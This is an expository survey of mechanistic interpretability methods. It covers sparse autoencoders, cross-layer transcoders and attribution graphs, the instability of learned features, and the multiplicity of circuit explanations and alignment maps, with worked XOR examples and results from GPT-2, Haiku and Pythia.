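A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that researchers intervene on, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that no short label fits because it responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Suppose two neurons represent concepts A, B and C. We can place the three directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a concept, we take the inner product of the activations with its direction and apply a ReLU. If only A is active, the inner products are 1, −0.5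 and −0.5, which give the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are active at once. The first neuron changes with all three concepts, so its activation alone tells us little.

### Learning sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that turns an activation vector x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list:

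f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ keeps the features non-negative and sets most of them to zero. Each feature has its own column of W_dec, which is its direction in activation space. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where S is a penalty on active features and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Training uses no labels. Researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts on which they are active.

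An SAE supplies new variables for one state of the network, but no equations that lead from one state to the next. A transcoder supplies both, because it predicts a feedforward layer's *output* from its input, using sparse features in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x^k for the residual stream at layer k, a^k for the features there and ŷ^l for the predicted output of layer l, the equations are

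a^k = JumpReLU(W_enc^k x^k)
ŷ^l = W_dec^(1→l) a^1 + … + W_dec^(l→l) a^l

JumpReLU returns its input if it exceeds a learned threshold and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the squared error ‖ŷ^l − y^l‖², summed over layers, plus a penalty of λ·tanh(c·‖W_dec,i‖·a_i) for each feature i. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

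### From the substitute to a graph

Replacing every feedforward output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model that can run by itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features, built from an 18-layer research model. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original for half of the prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

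That isn't accurate enough to explain individual answers, so for each prompt they build a *local* replacement model. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real feedforward output and the predicted one. These differences become error nodes in the graph, which affect later features but have no inputs of their own. The researchers also freeze the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. They do the same with the denominators used for normalisation. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold, so the edge from feature s to feature t has a simple weight:

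A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w_(s→t) is the sum over all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The edges into t, including those from error nodes and input tokens, add up to the value that is compared with t's threshold.

Suppose s has activation 2, each unit of activation adds (3, 1) to the residual stream, and t reads the stream with weights (0.1, 0.2). Then w is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the edge has weight 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the signal reaches t only through an attention head that copies vectors unchanged with an attention weight of 0.6, the edge has weight 0.6. In the original model, the attention weight depends on the prompt, and the graph doesn't show how.

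The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. An open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, now computes these graphs for any model that has trained transcoders, and lets users set features to chosen values.

### Adding 36 and 59

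Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph contains two main paths. On one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding numbers with those endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the other, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate features for a sum near 92. The two paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

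Ameisen and colleagues call the features for particular pairs lookup-table features, and show why something like them is necessary. A feature can detect the combination of a 6 and a 9, but no feature can detect a sum in one step. A feature is active when its input exceeds a threshold, and that input is a part that depends on the first number plus a part that depends on the second, p(x) + q(y). Suppose a feature is active whenever x + y = 5. Then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) both exceed the threshold. Together, p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4) add up to the same total as those two, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

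To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features in Haiku itself to the negative of their original activations. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole path for the last digit but left the path for size mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment therefore supports the separation into two paths better than it supports any account of what happens when one input is missing.

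Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same method in a more convincing test, one of the case studies in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active when Haiku predicts the year 1995 in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, here 1959 + 36. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Unlike suppression, the replacement had a specific predicted result, and the text doesn't look like arithmetic. Similarly, when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

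### Whose equations these are

No step of Haiku's program computes a feature for sums near 92. Researchers can calculate the feature's activation from the residual stream, but they can't overwrite it in Haiku as they could overwrite a neuron. So they work out how changing the activation would alter the transcoder's predictions, make the same change to Haiku's feedforward outputs over a range of layers, and run the remaining layers. In causal abstraction terms, the replacement model is a proposed high-level model, and these experiments test how closely the effects of an intervention in Haiku match the effects that the replacement model predicts.

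The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, but this is no evidence that it works in the same way, because the error nodes guarantee the match even if the transcoder has no features. Suppose a substitute for the XOR network's output equation, y = h1 − 2h2, has only h1 as a feature. At input (1,1) its equation is y = h1 + e, with an error node e = −2. The substitute returns 0, as it should, and also gives the right effect for setting h1 to 1, which is −1 in both models. But it can't represent do(h2 = 0), and if we change the input to (1,0) without recalculating e, it returns −1 instead of 1, because e stays fixed while the h2 term it replaces changes with the input.

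Some of the agreement in the intervention experiments is also automatic. With attention frozen, the same weights define the edge between two features and determine the direct effect of one on the other, so an experiment can hardly contradict the graph within the range of layers it alters. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is of indirect effects. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A in the original model should also lower C and change the output accordingly.

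Their broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, they ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence implied by the graph, including indirect paths. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short chains of features can be trusted more than long ones.

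The successful case studies are weaker evidence than they may appear. The researchers usually changed several features at once and typically used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so they used negative values. A transcoder's features are never negative, so these experiments also involve the unnatural states discussed in the previous section.

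A substitute model can make accurate predictions and still have a different causal structure from the original. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph of the 18-layer model built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaces the chain with features in layer 1 that act directly on all later layers. This graph is much easier to read, but its arrows are wrong if the 18-layer model actually renews the signal at each layer.

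### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that their published examples are successes. One major cause of failure is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that a feature marking the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because it did that through attention.

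Error nodes can also hide the explanation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused. Another problem is that the graphs show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that another one has switched off. For instance, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers, one has to know why the suppressed features are inactive.

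Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. Grouping features into supernodes helps, but the groups depend on the researcher's judgement.

### Different features from the same activations

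In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the hope that a large enough dictionary would list the network's true variables, which would be reasonable if larger dictionaries only added detail. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic, where atomic means that the units don't break down into simpler ones.

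In one test, researchers trained eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE (a cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Features with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice.

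In another test, they trained a new SAE on the feature directions of a large one. Many features broke down into simpler parts. The parts of a feature for Einstein, for example, included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. Suppose a network represents colour and shape by separate directions, with three possible values for each. An SAE with six features needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length √2. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but a penalty of λ times the total activation is 2λ for the first and about 1.41λ for the second. Training therefore favours the nine-feature SAE even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

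The two versions also support different interventions. With six features, setting "blue" to zero removes the colour and keeps the shape. With nine, setting "blue square" to zero removes both, and changing only the colour requires switching one feature off and another on. Joshi and colleagues note that an SAE provides a sparse basis that reconstructs the training data well, but its features need not be unique, even if they are interpretable. They point to methods that train on pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts. Under suitable assumptions, these methods provably recover the concepts that vary separately, up to their order and scale.

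The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed used in training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near the average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

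Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, and mentioned phrases more often for stable features.

Together, the unstable features occupied a lower-dimensional part of activation space than the stable ones, and this part was similar from run to run, so they weren't just noise. The runs apparently differed in which axes they used within the same subspace. Changing the whole subspace may therefore be a well-defined intervention even if changing one of its features isn't, because how the subspace is divided into features depends on the seed.

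Finding the same features repeatedly doesn't show that they are the right variables, since a bias in the training objective affects every run. If the penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", the combined feature may well appear in all 96 SAEs.

### The candidates compared

Sparse features have competitors, some of which need no second network:

| Unit | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
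|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | Few enough to test them all | Each has many roles |
| Attention heads | Show how information moves between tokens | One head may do several jobs, and others can compensate for its loss |
| Neurons | Part of the program, and easy to list | Often polysemantic, and groups are too numerous to search |
| Subspaces found with a hypothesis | Test a definite claim | Somebody has to supply the claim and suitable data |
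| Sparse features | Need no hypothesis and are often readable | Costly, incomplete, and dependent on dictionary size and seed |
| Nonlinear features | Can describe curved structure | Few methods look for them |
| Components of the weights | Describe parts of the computation itself | Early work is mostly on small networks |

Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing variables to suit the purpose. Testing every layer or head may be enough to find roughly where a behaviour is located. They recommend subspaces when the researcher has a clear hypothesis and sparse features otherwise. Their survey also cites experiments by Marks and colleagues in which ablating sparse features was significantly more effective than ablating neurons.

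Neurons are still a reasonable choice of unit, because an intervention on a neuron changes a value that the network really computes, so there is no substitute model whose faithfulness could be in doubt. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work by Bau and colleagues on image networks, which found neurons with recognisable meanings, such as neurons responsible for trees or windows in an image generator, and showed that manipulating them changed the network's behaviour. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. This means checking whether the rest of the population can carry out the computation without a selective neuron or, if the finding is a pattern across a population, whether a few neurons are enough.

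Nonlinear features matter because some concepts don't vary along a single scale. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a plane. No single direction captures the circle, and moving Monday's representation along a straight line soon leads to a point that represents no day. An SAE may assign a separate feature to each day without revealing the order of the days.

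Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply sparse autoencoders to neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations. A simple measure of contribution is the activation times the output's gradient with respect to it. In the XOR network at (1,1), h1 and h2 have activations 2 and 1 but contributions 2 and −2, so they work against each other. Melander and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this measure on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to look for groups of channels (sets of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) that contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. This is a good way to choose which neurons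 to change, but a contribution isn't a variable one can set, because it also depends on how the rest of the network responds.

Parameter decomposition looks for units in a network's weights by splitting the weights into a sum of simpler components, only a few of which are necessary for any one input. Ameisen and colleagues list it among the alternatives that have had initial success on a small scale. In an SCM, such a component is part of an equation, not the value of a variable, so removing it changes the function for all inputs, as a ROME edit does.

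This approach has its own uniqueness problem. The XOR network's output weights, (1, −2), can be split into (1, 0) and (0, −2), and removing the second component leaves a network that counts the ones in the input. They can also be split into (1, −1) and (0, −1), and removing the second component then leaves a network that computes OR. Preferring the split that needs fewer components per input doesn't help, because both need none for (0,0), one for (0,1) and (1,0), and two for (1,1).

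## Small logic networks: counting the explanations that fit

At least two high-level models of the XOR network pass every swap. Nobody can list all the explanations that fit a language model, but it is possible for a network with a handful of neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) listed them for networks trained on logic functions, to find out whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes a fixed set of tests. In most of their networks many passed, sometimes hundreds of thousands.

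### Two ways to search

Researchers looking for an explanation can first find a circuit and then work out what its neurons compute, or first choose an algorithm and then look for the neurons that carry its intermediate variables.

The main example of Méloux and colleagues is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. For the circuit-first search, they ran every combination of neurons and connections as its own network and kept the circuits that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, by dividing its activations into a low range for 0 and a high range for 1. They accepted a reading if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates that feed it.

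In our smaller XOR network, for example, h1 is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes h1 OR, and one between 1 and 2 makes it AND. The neuron h2 can only be AND. The neurons can't both be AND, because each would then have the same value on (0,0) as on (0,1), and the network's outputs on those inputs differ. The only reading left is that h1 is OR and h2 is AND.

If we add a neuron h3 identical to h2, let y = h1 − 2h2 − 2h3, and count any output above 1/2 as a 1, the network still computes XOR. It also does so if we delete h2 or h3, but not both. So even if we only delete whole neurons, three circuits now compute XOR: the full network, the network without h2, and the network without h3.

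For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues started from formulas for XOR made of AND, OR and NOT. There are 56 at the depth they allowed, but they tested only two in the main example. They tried every way of matching a formula's intermediate gates to groups of neurons and required an IIA of 1, meaning that every swap had to affect the output as the formula predicts.

### The counts

| Network | Explanations found circuit-first | Explanations found algorithm-first |
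|---|---|---|
| XOR, 3 neurons per hidden layer | 45,543 readings of 85 circuits | 159 placements of 2 formulas |
| Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians cover networks trained on various logic functions, excluding those where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement of a formula, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The circuit-first medians are too low because in this larger survey the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

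The tests do reject a larger share of the candidates in larger networks. Going from two to five neurons per layer raises the number of connections from 10 to 40, which multiplies the number of possible subsets of connections by about a billion, while the median number of explanations rises by a factor of 24,000. But an explanation is unique only if all the others fail, and more of them typically passed in the larger networks.

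When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, but only up to four. Training on noisy inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of readings, and it made no significant difference to the algorithm-first search. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Searching only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, they found 3,209 circuits.

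These numbers partly reflect how the researchers counted. If each of six hidden neurons had three possible readings, independent of the others, one circuit would have 3^6 = 729 interpretations, so the average of 535.8 per circuit could come from a few ambiguities that multiply. Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But in the XOR network with a spare neuron, h2 and h3 both carry AND, so saying that h2 carries it doesn't conflict with saying that h3 does. A more serious problem is that both formulas they tried in the main example passed, so a researcher who had thought of only one would have reported it as the network's algorithm.

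### Random networks as a control

A method that finds explanations too easily may also find them where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them seemed to respond.

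The paper recommends running the same interpretability method on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since the control measures what training added, and much of the information is present in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

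Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already applied statistical tests to six published circuits. The three strictest tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether deleting it removes all information about the task, and whether every connection in it is needed. The two circuits written into a network by hand passed all three. Of the four circuits from trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two, including the IOI circuit, passed none. All four still differed greatly from random parts of the model.

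Testing a method on random networks can reveal that it would explain anything. But if two explanations both fit the trained network much better than they fit random ones, this test gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Queries, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes many of the field's unreliable results to tasks that don't have a unique answer. It treats an explanation as a simplified substitute for the network, fitted to answer certain questions. Three choices define the task:

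- μ, a distribution over causal queries, such as what the output would be if a given neuron were 0;
- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits;
- D, a measure of how far one answer is from another.

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher declared unimportant in advance. IIA equals 1 − L in the special case where the queries are swaps, the candidates are alignments, and each answer is either right or wrong.

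The paper's minimal example is a network whose input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. The four candidate circuits keep neither neuron, only A, only B, or both, and set the rest to 0. Intervening on a neuron has no effect in a circuit that lacks it.

| Circuit | Error on ordinary inputs | Y when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Y when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
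|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | p | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *The network itself* | | 1 | 1 |

If the only query is the output on ordinary inputs, three circuits answer every query correctly. Preferring the smallest still leaves two, one containing only neuron A and the other only neuron B. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so any rule that treats them alike must rank their circuits equally. Queries that set a neuron to 1 leave only the third circuit, because each one-neuron circuit gets one of them wrong.

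Dropping queries can't narrow the set of perfect explanations as adding them can. A perfect explanation has to answer every query correctly, so dropping one can't rule out a candidate and may let more qualify. This argument assumes that some candidate is perfect, which is rarely true of large networks. Suppose two explanations are tied because each gets a different query wrong. Dropping one of those queries breaks the tie, but only because the winner's error is no longer counted.

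In the example, the only circuit that correctly predicts every intervention is the complete network. This isn't a problem with two neurons, but the same may be true of a large model, where the complete network is too complicated to serve as an explanation.

Swaps are also less decisive than the example may suggest. Setting A to 1 is equivalent to swapping in its value from an input with X = 1, and here that rules out the wrong circuits. But in the XOR experiment, two formulas passed every swap. IIA tests each formula only by swapping the neurons assigned to that formula's variables.

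### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to a circuit they already have. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a search that penalised reusing connections from earlier circuits. For the IOI task in GPT-2, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one, although they shared only 96 connections.

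Deleting only the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, even though the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's connections. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. If the latter is true, the second circuit is better evidence of what could be built from GPT-2's parts than of how GPT-2 completes a sentence.

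Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took groups of 12 neurons in three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one case, copying a group's activations from a question about the main character of *The Lion King* made a model answer "Simba" to a harder question whose answer was "Scar". On some questions, copying the full group's activations reversed the model's preference. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each do the same on 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

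Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz calls the comparison exploratory because the cut-off was chosen after seeing some of the results. A narrow lead may be easier to overturn, in which case the number of alternatives partly measures the model's confidence.

Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency range generally helped on the other ranges too. In the four larger models, a core shared by the circuits for most ranges recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check their tests, the researchers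 trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. We therefore can't count mechanisms by counting circuits, and researchers have to test each circuit under the conditions that produced the others.

### Missing evidence, simplicity and usefulness

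A realist about mechanisms, who believes that a network implements one particular algorithm, can accept all these counts and reply that the tests were too weak to find it. There is a precedent in research on networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of five objects applied in sequence. Two research teams had published different explanations of such networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had overlooked and used it to bring the two accounts closer together. They then turned their explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on reorderings of five objects, while the earlier explanations yielded no useful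 guarantee.

The circuit-first counts are compatible with this reply. Running a circuit alone is an easy test to pass, much like the query about ordinary inputs in the example with A and B, and further interventions would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. The reply is less convincing for rival algorithms. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight, so any missing evidence would have to come from tests they hadn't run. But if two descriptions are translations of each other, as the two high-level models of our XOR network are, no test can distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues compare this possibility to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions.

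Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simpler theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, defend simplicity as a guide to truth but distinguish three measures that can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. In the experiments on logic networks, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. Preferring simplicity doesn't help us choose between A and B, but that tie matters little because "either copy is enough" is a complete answer.

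A pragmatist may not mind having several explanations if the one she uses makes good predictions and helps her control the model. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if explanations that would fail elsewhere also fail the test. For example, the circuit with only A predicts every ordinary output, but an engineer who relied on it and removed A to keep Y at 0 would find that nothing changed. How much of an explanation has to be unique depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right group of dimensions, while editing its knowledge requires the right individual ones.

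The counts support the pragmatist's view, as long as she specifies which interventions her explanation has to predict. A realist can still look for better tests, but the counts undermine the common practice of finding one explanation that passes and calling it the network's algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit.

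## Untrained language models matched to a chosen algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a rotation of the activations, but the theory of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear alignment maps. Some networks may need them, since a network built from nonlinear functions need not keep its variables along straight lines. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers who may use any invertible map can match a network to *any* algorithm that solves the same task, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and again got an IIA of 100%.

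### What the theorem assumes

An alignment map here consists of one invertible function per layer, which turns the layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. Some coordinates stand for variables of the algorithm. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs or from earlier swaps, as in ordinary experiments. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and for digital images.
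2. No two inputs lead to the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network give that output. No input has to produce this setting.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in a suitable order, with a spare coordinate in each layer.
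5. The network solves the task.

### Building the map

The XOR network used so far doesn't qualify, because the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) lead to the same hidden state. Here is another network for XOR, which copies its inputs and then compares them:

h1 = x1, h2 = x2
output 1 if |h1 − h2| > 1/2, otherwise 0

Suppose we want to "find" an algorithm that first computes the OR of the inputs, then outputs 1 if the OR is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. The hidden layer contains only copies of the inputs, but we can still build a perfect alignment.

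We number the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) from 1 to 4, and the map sends the hidden state for input n to the coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate represents OR. If it is 1, OR is 0, and if it is 2, 3 or 4, OR is 1. The second coordinate is spare.

With input 1 as the base and input 4 as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 1). No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state they map back to. The pair also identifies both inputs, so we can work out the algorithm's prediction. OR is 1 in the source and the base inputs are both 0, so the output should be 1, and we map (4, 1) back to a hidden state that gives 1, such as (41, 0). If we exchange base and source, the pair is (1, 4) and the prediction is 0, so we map that pair back to (14, 14).

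The algorithm predicts 1 for seven of the twelve mixed pairs and 0 for the other five, and we give each pair its own hidden state with the right output. In the other four swaps, the base and source are the same input, so the network returns to its original state and produces its ordinary output. All 16 swaps succeed, and only the four same-input swaps need assumption 5.

We could match the network to a different algorithm for XOR just by rewriting the list of destinations and relabeling the first coordinate. The algorithm's answers come from our list, and the network only turns a state like (41, 0) into a 1.

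Sutter and colleagues do the same for infinitely many inputs, one layer at a time. There are more real numbers than items on any list, so a single coordinate can identify the entire input. If a hidden state clearly gives a certain output, all nearby states give it too, so there is always an unused state for the next combination. When a swap replaces the other coordinates, the spare coordinate preserves information about the base input.

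### Where the assumptions fail

Real networks may violate most of these assumptions. ReLU can merge different inputs because it turns every negative value into 0. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely map different inputs to different activations, but they treat activations as real numbers, which computers store only to limited precision. Assumption 3 can fail in a language model whose hidden state is much smaller than its vocabulary, since some tokens may never get the highest score, although the researchers cite evidence that this is rare.

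The first experiment uses inputs made of real numbers, which can't be listed. More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover the most striking results, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task. The example suggests that this may not matter much, because only swaps between an input and itself depend on the network's own answer.

### Equality and the distributive law

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best groups of them. The linear maps are rotations, as in DAS. The nonlinear maps are RevNets, neural networks that are invertible by design and become more flexible with more layers or more neurons per layer.

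The first experiment repeated the hierarchical equality task, which asks whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false, with a network of three 16-neuron layers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two equalities dropped substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with ten-layer nonlinear maps. The earlier conclusion about where the network represents the equalities therefore depended on the kind of map. The most flexible map still scored above 80% in a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

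For the algorithm that copies the first object into a variable, IIA stayed around 50% with every map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The network apparently hadn't lost the information, since 1.28 million random inputs all had different hidden states. A nonlinear map got more than 99% of its training examples right when trained on 1,000, but never more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million. The most likely explanation is that the required function was too complicated for the RevNet.

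Another experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which algorithm each network had been trained to follow. Let A, B and C each represent whether a certain pair of objects is equal. The task is to compute (A and B) or (B and C), which is the same as B and (A or C). Sutter and colleagues trained one network so that swaps in its second layer followed the first formula, and another so that they followed the second. They then looked for both algorithms in both networks.

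| Formula built into the network | IIA for that formula, rotation | IIA for the other formula, rotation | IIA for either formula, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | Near 1.00 | About 0.75 | Near 1.00 |
| B and (A or C) | Near 1.00 | About 0.65 | Near 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while nonlinear maps couldn't tell the two apart.

### Pythia before and after training

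The language models came from the Pythia family, whose developers published checkpoints saved throughout training. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Each swap replaced half of the new coordinates in the model's middle layer.

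Of the four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training, and rotations came close only once training was complete. The scores of simpler maps therefore tracked the model's ability to do the task more closely.

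Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representations, but admit they can't formally justify the inference. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

The training and test sentences in these experiments differed but could share names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. In the trained model, a nonlinear map still aligned perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. An untrained model has no general way of turning "the other person" into a name, so the map probably has to learn to produce each name individually.

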